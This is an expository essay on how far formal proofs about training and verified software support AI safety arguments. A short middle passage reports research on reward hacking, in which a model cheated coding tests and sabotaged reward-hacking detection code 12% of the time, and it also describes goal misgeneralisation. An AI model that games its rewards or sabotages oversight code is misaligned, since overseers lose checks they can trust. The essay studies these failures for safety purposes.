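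The hypothesis of a Lean theorem can be a proved bound or a measured one. If someone has proved the bound in Lean, the kernel checks that proof along with the rest. If the bound was measured, it remains an assumption of the theorem, and the evidence for it is a record of the measurements, including the run, the checkpoints, the data and how large the error could be. This record provides little evidence about the next training run, which would need its own measurements.

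## What does convergence of training say about the behaviour of the trained model?

Suppose a proof or measurements show that the hypotheses of the descent and contraction lemmas hold for a training run. A safety argument might then claim that the parameters converge, that the loss is low on the *training distribution* (the source of the training examples), and that the model behaves acceptably in use. The lemmas support these three claims to very different degrees.

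| Claim | Lemmas that support it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters converge | contraction with Banach's theorem, or the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz results for non-convex losses | nothing, if the hypotheses hold |
| The loss is low on the training distribution | a bound on the optimisation error, plus one on the generalisation gap, such as the bound from stability | a minimum that is itself low |
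| The model behaves acceptably in use | none | inputs in use that resemble the training inputs, and an objective under which a low loss means acceptable behaviour |

A run can converge to a point where the loss is high, as the run on cos x did. The loss can also go to zero while the parameters grow without limit, as with log(1 + e⁻ˣ). Even when a run converges to a low loss, the model can still give useless answers.

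### Two features that agree in training

*Ridge regression* predicts a target y with a weighted sum of features, and adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared error. Suppose a mail filter has two features. Feature x₁ is +1 if an attachment contains malicious code and −1 if it doesn't, and x₂ is +1 if the sender is unknown and −1 if the sender is known. The target equals x₁, and in the training data the two features always agree. The objective is then

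F(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

At the minimum both slopes are zero, so w₁ + w₂ − 1 + λw₁ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ − 1 + λw₂ = 0. The two weights are therefore equal, and each is 1/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.01, each weight is about 0.4975. The filter then predicts 0.995 when the answer is 1, and the training loss without the penalty is about 0.000012.

All the optimisation lemmas apply. The curvature of F is 2.01 when both weights rise together and 0.01 when one rises as the other falls. A step size of 0.5 gives q = 0.995, so every run converges to the same weights. The generalisation gap is zero because every example from the training distribution has the same loss.

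If an attacker sends malicious code from an account the recipient knows, then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and the filter predicts 0.4975 − 0.4975 = 0. It also predicts 0 for a harmless attachment from an unknown sender. Whenever the features have opposite signs, the prediction is 0 whatever the correct answer, and the loss is 0.5, about 40,000 times the training loss.

Training even leads away from the right answer. The weights (1, 0) are correct on every input, but the penalised objective is 0.005 there and 0.0025 at its minimum. A run that starts at (1, 0) lowers the objective at every step, as the descent lemma guarantees, and after about 920 steps its two weights differ by less than 0.01.

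Contraction guarantees only that a run converges to the point determined by the objective. Suppose an engineer penalises w₂ a hundred times as heavily as w₁. The weights converge to about (0.98, 0.01), and the filter predicts 0.97x₁ when the features disagree, which is nearly right. If the engineer swaps the penalties, the filter predicts −0.97x₁, so it passes malicious code from known senders and blocks harmless files from strangers. The two objectives have the same curvatures and reach the same training loss, so any theorem that refers only to curvature, step size and training loss applies equally to both.

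Training data in which the features sometimes disagree would also help. If they disagree in a fraction p of the examples, those examples pull the difference w₁ − w₂ towards 1 with strength 2p, while the penalty pulls it towards 0 with strength λ. The prediction when the features disagree is then 2p/(2p + λ) times x₁. With λ = 0.01, this is 0.17x₁ if the features disagree in 0.1% of the training data, 0.67x₁ at 1% and 0.91x₁ at 5%.

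A low training loss can still limit the average loss in use if the inputs don't change too much. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in training, the average loss in use is at most r times the average on the training distribution, because the loss is never negative. An input that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand makes r at least 1,000. In the mail example no finite r exists, since the attacker's combination never occurred in training. People who look for a model's failures will choose inputs that make r large.

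Even when r is 1, the average loss can be low despite rare failures. A filter that wrongly predicts 0 on one in 40,000 attachments and is exactly right on the others also has a loss of about 0.000012.

### Objectives that select unwanted behaviour

The mail filter's objective was reasonable for its training data. In other cases, the objective itself rewards something its designers didn't want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the intended task, such as making a test suite report success when the code doesn't work.

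MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as exiting the test program early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as one would expect from training that raises reward, but it also started to misbehave on other tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

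In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away. So two training runs can both produce models that cheat to earn reward but behave very differently elsewhere, as with the two penalties for the mail filter. The 12% is not an estimate for ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them.

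A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with agents trained on Procgen, a set of computer games with automatically generated levels. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. More varied training levels reduced the problem, as a larger p does for the mail filter.

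*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, from *capability misgeneralisation*, in which it becomes incompetent. Suppose an agent plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions make the agent more competent at achieving outcomes that score highly, even if the scores are systematically wrong. In that case, an agent with a theorem guaranteeing small prediction errors could be more dangerous than one that predicts less accurately.

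The choice of objective can rule out some of these failures in theory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected reward over the training levels, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected *regret*. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and it is largest in the levels where the agent does worst by this measure.

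Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level in 1,000, and reaching it is worth 1. An agent that always runs to the end loses 0.001 in expected reward, so a training procedure that gets within 0.001 of the optimum may produce it. But the agent's regret in those levels is 1, so a procedure that gets within 0.001 of the smallest possible worst-case regret can't produce it.

In the paper's grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the minimax policy. The theorem assumes that training gets close to this policy, so applying it requires an optimisation result of a kind that is hard to obtain for neural networks. It also covers only the levels that the designers' generator can produce.

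### Compact proofs

The alternative is to take the final weights as given and prove something about the function they compute. Such a proof doesn't depend on a smoothness constant, the step size, or how the training run went.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each model had one layer and one attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much it draws on each input. It received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and was trained to output the largest. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

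Their proofs have two parts. One is a program C that computes a number from a model's weights. The other is a theorem that, for any weights in this architecture, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running C on a model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations C performs.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. Shorter proofs use what the researchers learned about how the model works through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. They also prove that if the model is correct on certain simpler sequences, it is correct on the full sequence.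 Each simpler sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also assume the worst case over all sufficiently small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
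| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the simplified description more closely.

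Small errors are the main obstacle. An interpretation always leaves out some small parts of the network. Like the perturbation bound, a proof has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

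Later papers apply the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the middle layer of a network adds numbers on a clock face, which earlier work had left unexplained, and gives a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation of how the networks do this guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for roughly half of them and nothing above 0% for the others. In many of these others, the researchers found specific ways in which the network departed from the explanation. Attempting the proof was therefore a good test of whether they understood the network.

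People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of a model in terms of one shared set of features. The error in this description obeys

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

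where K limits how much the layer can stretch distances. This has the same form as the perturbation bound, except that nothing forces K to be below 1. If each layer can double a distance, twenty layers can multiply an early error by a million.

The resulting guarantees are useless for a full model, but not for a single layer of the type the paper examines. Most of its experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Part of the error comes from features that act together on the same neuron. With ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature at a neuron accounts on average for 30% of the total feature activity there. The researchers added a penalty that raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. This should make proofs easier, but it has not yet made one work for a whole model.

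One response is to give up the guarantee and aim for a good estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) follows the statistics of the inputs through the layers of a simple network. For wide networks with random weights, this estimates the expected loss better than running the network on random inputs. The paper conjectures that an analysis of the weights can match any estimation procedure if it can also use the training trajectory, or whatever process selected the weights. If this is right, facts about training could help us estimate how the finished network behaves. But safety arguments are often about rare failures, which an estimate that is usually close can miss.

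### What neural network verifiers can prove

Engineers can also use a general-purpose *neural network verifier*, which takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find a *counterexample* where it fails.

Most verifiers compute bounds layer by layer. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic bounds the output by 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier can split the region at x = 0. In each half, one term is always 0, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds. Larger networks may need many splits, since the number of cases can double with each neuron.

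*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of these tools. The competition had 553 networks and 3,618 *instances*, each a network with one property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

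| Benchmark | Networks | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | conditions on collision-avoidance advice over regions of aircraft states | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | all points in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases get the same class | 418 proved and 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | small pixel changes don't change the answer | 0 proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |
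| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | pixel changes of up to 1/255 don't change the answer | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | changes to selected pixels, from one to all of them, don't change the answer | 18 proved, of 18 |

Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days to check, but three tools have now settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per property. These properties are among the most useful for safety because they cover whole regions of the situations an aircraft can be in. Covering whole regions is much easier with ACAS Xu's five inputs than with thousands.

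For the large image networks, the properties checked are mostly *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular image don't change the answer. The verifier does not check whether the network is right about other images. Even local robustness can be hard to obtain. One network for small photographs, trained to be easy to verify, classified 57% of its test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on only 35% of the test images for pixel changes of up to 8/255.

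A count of proved properties is also only as reliable as the tools that report them, and some of these tools have numerical flaws. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

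A verifier could easily find the mail filter's fault. If x₁ = 1, x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, and the prediction must be above 0.5, the verifier returns x₂ = −1 as a counterexample. But if the check covers only inputs within 0.1 of the training example (1, 1), the prediction stays between 0.89 and 1.1, and the verifier proves that the requirement holds. To find the fault, someone has to think of the case where a known sender attaches malicious code, or at least specify a region that includes it.

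Such regions are hard to describe for language. The safeNLP classifiers take as input a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence, and the verifier checks boxes in the space of those numbers. The classifiers failed on 61% of the boxes, and even where they passed, a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

Researchers have also proved narrower facts about the insides of language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about one input, such as which few words receive the most attention, to a small neighbourhood around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It removes the model's normalisation steps, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and uses a solver to verify a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The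 proof covers a declared set of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

Verification usually covers one set of weights, so any further training requires a new check. The verification tool NNV can also verify a network whose weights vary within a region. If contraction ensures that every training run ends in that region, the verified property also holds for networks from future runs.

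In the mail example, any run that starts within distance 2 of the fixed point is within 0.01 of it after 1,060 steps. That difference changes the prediction by at most 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. All these runs therefore predict between 0.98 and 1.01 for malicious code from an unknown sender, and within 0.015 of 0 for malicious code from a known one. Contraction thus proves that retraining from another starting point will not fix the filter. The same argument would apply to a language model only if its training contracted, which is unlikely under ordinary settings given the negative curvature that Cai and colleagues measured.

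## Does a theorem about real numbers hold for the program that runs?

The descent and contraction lemmas are about an algorithm that uses real numbers. Several layers separate that algorithm from the chips that run the training, and each layer can behave differently from the one above it.

| Layer | What can differ from the layer above |
|---|---|
| Algorithm over real numbers | (the lemmas describe this layer) |
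| Floating-point algorithm | every result is rounded, and very large values overflow |
| Source code | programmers choose loops and storage layouts, and make mistakes |
| Machine code | the compiler can reorder or mistranslate operations |
| Libraries and runtime | other people's code handles memory, files and matrix products |
| Hardware | parallel units add numbers in varying orders, and chips occasionally fail |

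A refinement proves that one layer does exactly what the layer above it does. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The specification asks for the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. The Rust code avoids division by multiplying x by 1,290,168, dropping the last 32 binary digits of the product to get a quotient, and subtracting 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1, which leaves the correct remainder, 1,671.

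Their Lean theorem states that this code returns the right remainder without crashing if x is below 6,658. The code needs some limit of this kind because at x = 2,173,836 the quotient is one too large and the subtraction goes below zero.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running program. For SymCrypt, it includes the Rust compiler, two tools that translate the Rust code into Lean, the Lean kernel, and descriptions of special processor instructions that the researchers transcribed from vendors' manuals. It also includes the formal versions of the cryptographic standards, which people must check against the originals. The proofs, about 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, are not in the trusted base, so it doesn't matter that AI agents wrote most of them. The theorems don't cover leaks of secret data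 through timing.

### Rounding

Floating-point code can't refine a real-number algorithm in this exact sense, because it computes different numbers. Each floating-point format has a fixed number of significant binary digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8. Just below 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004.

Suppose gradient descent minimizes the loss x²/2 with a step size of 0.001, starting at x = 1. Over the real numbers, each step multiplies x by 0.999, so x converges to 0. In bfloat16, 0.999 rounds to 1, so x never moves. The descent lemma guarantees that the first step lowers the loss by about 0.001, but in bfloat16 the loss doesn't change.

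The perturbation bound allows for this. With a rounding error of 0.001 per step and q = 0.999, the bound on the run's eventual distance from the minimum is 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1, which is exactly where the run is stuck. Kellison, Tekriwal and colleagues, in *Towards Verified Rounding Error Analysis for Stationary Iterative Methods*, warn that rounding errors seen in practice can prevent a program from converging as its algorithm should. Engineers usually avoid this particular failure by keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

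Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most large models, splits a long sum among many units. If it adds the partial sums in a different order on each run, the same program can produce slightly different results from the same data. A theorem about such a program has to cover every order that can occur.

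### The Jacobi solver

*Verified Correctness, Accuracy, and Convergence of a Stationary Iterative Linear Solver* (Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues, 2023) probably gives the most complete published chain of proof from a contraction argument to a real program. It uses Coq to verify a C program that solves systems of linear equations Ax = b by the Jacobi method. Each round of the method solves the first equation for the first unknown, the second for the second, and so on, using the values from the previous round for all the other unknowns.

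The equations 10u + v = 12 and u + 10v = 21 have the solution u = 1, v = 2. The update replaces u with (12 − v)/10 and v with (21 − u)/10. Starting from (0, 0), it gives (1.2, 2.1), then (0.99, 1.98), then (1.002, 2.001), and the larger of the two errors falls from 2 to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002.

This is also a run of gradient descent on the loss 5u² + uv + 5v² − 12u − 21v. The gradient is (10u + v − 12, u + 10v − 21), so a step with η = 0.1 is the same as the Jacobi update. The curvatures are 9 and 11, so the formula for the best contraction factor gives (11 − 9)/(11 + 9) = 0.1, as observed. More generally, when A is symmetric with positive curvatures, the Jacobi method is gradient descent on a quadratic loss with a separate step size for each parameter. A verified Jacobi solver is therefore close to a verified training program for a very simple model.

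*Formalization of Asymptotic Convergence for Stationary Iterative Methods*, a Coq development from 2022, includes a theorem that, over the real numbers, the Jacobi method converges to the solution if and only if all the eigenvalues of a certain matrix, computed from A, have magnitude below 1. The floating-point theorem requires additional conditions, and its proof has three parts.

The first part bounds the rounding error. Each round consists mainly of *dot products*, the sums written u·v in the lemmas. If each operation has a relative error of at most δ, a dot product with n terms is wrong by at most

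((1 + δ)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the sizes of the products),

plus a tiny amount for numbers very close to zero. With 64-bit numbers and a million terms, the first factor is about 10⁻¹⁰. With 32-bit numbers it is about 0.06. In bfloat16 it would reach 48 after only a thousand terms, so the bound would be useless. (GPUs usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, for this reason.)

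The second part combines the rounding error with the contraction. Larger numbers have larger rounding errors, so the error in one round is not below a fixed δ, as in the simple perturbation bound. It is at most c‖x_k‖ + s for some small constants c and s. Let r be the contraction factor over the real numbers, x* the solution, and d_k the distance from x_k to x*. Since ‖x_k‖ is at most d_k + ‖x*‖,

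d_{k+1} ≤ r·d_k + c‖x_k‖ + s ≤ (r + c)·d_k + (c‖x*‖ + s).

This has the form of the perturbation bound, but the factor has risen from r to r + c, so an algorithm that contracts over the real numbers may lose its guarantee. With 64-bit numbers, c is small enough that it rarely matters. But when r is 0.998, as in the earlier case where L was a thousand times μ, a c of 0.003 raises the factor above 1.

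This argument assumes that no number overflows, which Tekriwal and colleagues also prove. Their proof requires fifteen conditions. In every row of A, the diagonal entry must exceed the combined sizes of the other entries. The requested accuracy must be coarse enough to reach despite rounding, and the program must be allowed at least as many rounds as a formula specifies. Most of the other conditions limit the sizes of the inputs and intermediate results. Tekriwal and colleagues concede that such a list might be hard to trust without a machine-checked proof. However, a program can check all the conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of non-zero entries in A. No such quick check exists for the smoothness of a neural network's loss.

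The third part is a refinement proof. The C program stores only the non-zero entries of A, while the floating-point model uses plain matrices, and the proof establishes that their results match. Together the parts form one theorem, which states that if the inputs meet the fifteen conditions, the C program finds an answer of the requested accuracy within the permitted number of rounds. If the inputs don't meet them, the program still detects any overflow correctly.

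### Compilers

The Jacobi theorem is about C source code, which a compiler has to translate before a processor can run it. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that covers C programs free of *undefined behaviour*, meaning operations such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C language prescribes no result. If CompCert successfully compiles such a program, any observable behaviour of the assembly code it produces is one that the source program allows.

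The theorem covers compilation from the parsed program to an abstract form of the assembly code. The parser, the assembler and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one file, are in the trusted base.

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the verified core of CompCert from Coq (now called Rocq) to Lean. One expert directing AI agents took about six weeks, whereas the first version of CompCert took about three person-years. The agents first translated all the definitions and theorem statements, but an audit found that 1,091 of the statements had become `True`, which has a trivial proof. After repairs, the team proved all 4,908 items on its list, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

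Moving to Lean changed the trusted base but didn't shrink it much. The original verified C compiler depends on Rocq's kernel and on the OCaml compiler and runtime. The Lean version depends on Lean's kernel, compiler, and runtime, and on an unverified C compiler that turns Lean's output into machine code.

CompCert uses unverified code for one of its hardest steps, assigning variables to processor registers. A small verified program then checks the result. If the assignment is wrong, compilation fails instead of producing wrong machine code.

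### A fault in the Lean runtime

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and its proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes testing the library with *fuzzers*, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests wouldn't know that the code had been verified.

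The fuzzers found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code in 105,823,818 runs. This is good evidence that the verification worked, since compression libraries in C have a long history of such faults. But the tests found two faults outside the part the proofs covered.

One fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, computing the sum with 64-bit integers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the computed sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more than that. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending. It is a failed refinement like the one in the SymCrypt example, because 64-bit addition matches whole-number addition only when the sum is below 2⁶⁴. Programs that rely on Lean's runtime, including CompCert4Lean,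 have this code in their trusted base.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader takes the size of the contents from the file's header without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. Similarly, according to kirancodes.me, Yang and others tested CompCert with random programs in 2011 and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

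### Proofs about machine code

Another approach is to prove a theorem about the compiled program instead of the source code. Google DeepMind did this in November 2026 with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that verified part of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Because the proof applies to the machine code, the trusted base contains a formal description of the processor instead of the compiler and the definition of the programming language. This description covers what each instruction does, how registers and memory work, and what happens when the program calls the Linux operating system.

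According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the machine code. People have to trust far fewer lines. Libnanews' *Signal* reports about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, one for every 250 lines of proof. The DeepMind researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

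The theorems cover how two people set up a shared secret and how the app keeps changing the keys afterwards. They establish confidentiality, authentication, and some protection after an attacker has obtained a key. They assume, but do not prove, that the basic cryptographic routines behave correctly. Ho and colleagues have verified routines of this kind for Microsoft's SymCrypt, but those proofs don't show that Signal's routines satisfy the assumptions.

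To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into the code. The system proved that both resulting versions were insecure, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports. The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Google would not disclose the project's cost.

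ETV Bharat also says the proof covers the exact code that runs on devices, which seems too strong. Libnanews reports that the researchers verified a version built for Linux on one type of processor, not every phone or configuration. Compiling the library for another system, or with a newer compiler, generally produces different machine code, so someone would have to redo at least part of the proof.

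### Gradients in Lean

Two projects have applied similar methods to training itself. The earlier is Certigrad, a system that Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built for training models that contain random steps. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes the system and their proof in Lean that the gradient estimates the system samples are unbiased. The noisy versions of the descent and contraction lemmas require this hypothesis.

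The proof is about real numbers, however, while the system ran with floating-point numbers and used an unverified numerical library for matrix arithmetic. An estimate that is correct on average before rounding may not be correct on average afterwards. If the correct gradient is always 1.001, for example, bfloat16 rounds it to 1 every time, and taking more samples doesn't remove the error.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) includes floating-point arithmetic in the formal model. A user defines a network once, and Lean can interpret it over real numbers for proofs, over 32-bit numbers for running the network, or over intervals for computing bounds. This avoids a common problem where the version of a network that engineers export to a verifier differs slightly from the one they run. For example, the two may treat the edges of an image differently, or hide different words from the attention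 heads. A theorem proved about the exported version may then not hold for the one that runs.

TorchLean also includes a theorem about *backpropagation*, the standard method for computing gradients, which works backwards through a network one operation at a time. By the theorem, backpropagation computes the true derivative for every supported network if the derivative rule for each operation is correct at the values that occur. This condition fails for max(0, x) when x is 0, because that function has no derivative there.

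Defining the network once ensures that the real-number and 32-bit versions have the same structure, but their results can still differ. TorchLean supplies a model of rounding, and the user has to prove a bound on the difference for each network. The proofs do not cover computation on a GPU. George and colleagues treat the GPU routines for matrix products, attention and similar operations as external code, and clearly mark where a computation passes to them.

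### What a GPU training run would need

No published proof seems to cover a whole training run on GPUs. The Jacobi program runs on one processor and performs its additions in a fixed order. A proof about GPU training would have to cover many possible orders of addition, along with the GPU routines, the compiler that translates them, and the messages between thousands of chips. Proving a theorem about the compiled code instead, as DeepMind did for Signal, would require a complete formal description of the GPU's instructions, including how its matrix units round.

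The lemma at the top of the chain would also be weaker. The Jacobi proof depends on contraction, which ordinary neural network training doesn't satisfy. Descent needs less, and it tolerates some error. Suppose the program uses a gradient that is wrong by at most g, and the step size is at most 1/L. The derivation of the descent lemma then gives

f(new x) ≤ f(x) − (η/2)(‖∇f(x)‖² − g²).

So the loss falls as long as the true gradient is longer than g. In the bfloat16 example, rounding changed the step by 0.001. With η = 0.001, this has the same effect as a gradient error of 1, the full length of the gradient, so the bound does not guarantee a decrease.

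With this formula, a proof about the training code only has to show that the errors in a step, from all sources, add up to at most g, not that the code computes the same numbers as the algorithm. Even this is hard for a large network, because worst-case rounding bounds grow from layer to layer and a single hardware fault can cause an error of any size. The formula also still requires the smoothness hypothesis, and training runs at the edge of stability violate it.

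### Rounding and neural network verifiers

The same gap affects proofs about finished networks. Most verifiers analyse a neural network over real numbers, or with a simplified model of rounding, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this difference can be exploited to refute robustness claims, and Szász and others argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network without being sound for the deployed one.

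As an artificial example, suppose a network computes (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. Over the real numbers the output is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the output is 0 for all of these inputs. If the chip subtracts the two large numbers first, the output is x again. So the proved property can hold on one machine and fail on another with the same weights and number format.

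Ordinary networks don't contain such terms unless someone adds them deliberately. Their rounding errors are much smaller, and usually change an answer only when two answers have almost the same score. In principle, it is also simple to allow for rounding in the proof. If rounding changes each score by at most β, a proof in real arithmetic that the right answer leads by more than 2β also covers the deployed network. For example, if β is 0.00001, a proved lead of 0.0001 is enough. But β must be a proved bound for every machine and every order of addition the network will use, and for deep networks a worst-case β may be larger than any lead the verifier can prove.

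### Checking the result instead of the program

CompCert's register assignment suggests a cheaper way to use a proof, which is to let unverified code find an answer and have verified code check it. For a loss F whose curvatures are all at least μ > 0, the gradient at any point x limits its distance from the minimum x*:

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖/μ.

In the Jacobi example, the third round reached (1.002, 2.001), where the gradient is (0.021, 0.012) and has length 0.0242. With μ = 9, the point is at most 0.0027 from the solution, and the actual distance is 0.0022. This bound holds no matter how the point was found, so the trusted base doesn't need to include the program that found it, its compiler or its hardware. We still have to trust the value of μ and the code that computes one gradient. That code runs only once, so it can use slow, carefully verified arithmetic.

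Neural network losses don't curve upwards everywhere, so a small gradient gives no such bound. A checker can still compute the final loss or verify a property of the finished weights. TorchLean verifies such properties using *certificates*, which record the bounds an outside verifier found. Lean checks each certificate against its own definition of the network, so we don't have to trust the outside verifier.

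Checking that a training run followed its stated algorithm is harder. A checker can restart the run from a saved checkpoint and repeat a stretch of it, but rounding may differ between the two machines, so the parameters won't match exactly. If each exact training step multiplies the distance between any two parameter settings by at most q < 1, the checker can calculate how large a mismatch to accept. Two runs that start from the same checkpoint, with errors of at most δ per step, never get further apart than 2δ/(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.000001, rounding alone can't explain a distance above 0.00002. Without contraction, rounding differences can keep growing until the checker can't tell them from a deliberate change to the training.

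## Can the checker and the formal statement be trusted?

A Lean proof supports a safety argument only if Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs and the formal statement means what readers think it means. Lean doesn't guarantee either condition. Between July and September 2026, its developers fixed eight *soundness bugs*, which let someone prove `False`, a statement that has no valid proof. Any statement follows from `False`, including the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation. Wrong or empty formal statements are probably a greater risk, because they can occur even when Lean works perfectly.

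### Soundness bugs in Lean

Patrick Hulin found the first of the eight bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1. Exploiting it requires a malicious *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean while it builds a proof. Such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger.

Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug, which Lean's developers fixed six days later in version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). A proof that exploited it could also pass *comparator*, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors. The independent kernel nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

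The notes for Lean version 4.33.0 list three more soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models and reported them, and version 4.34.0 fixed them (Lean, 2026). The table covers the five bugs for which the notes name a finder.

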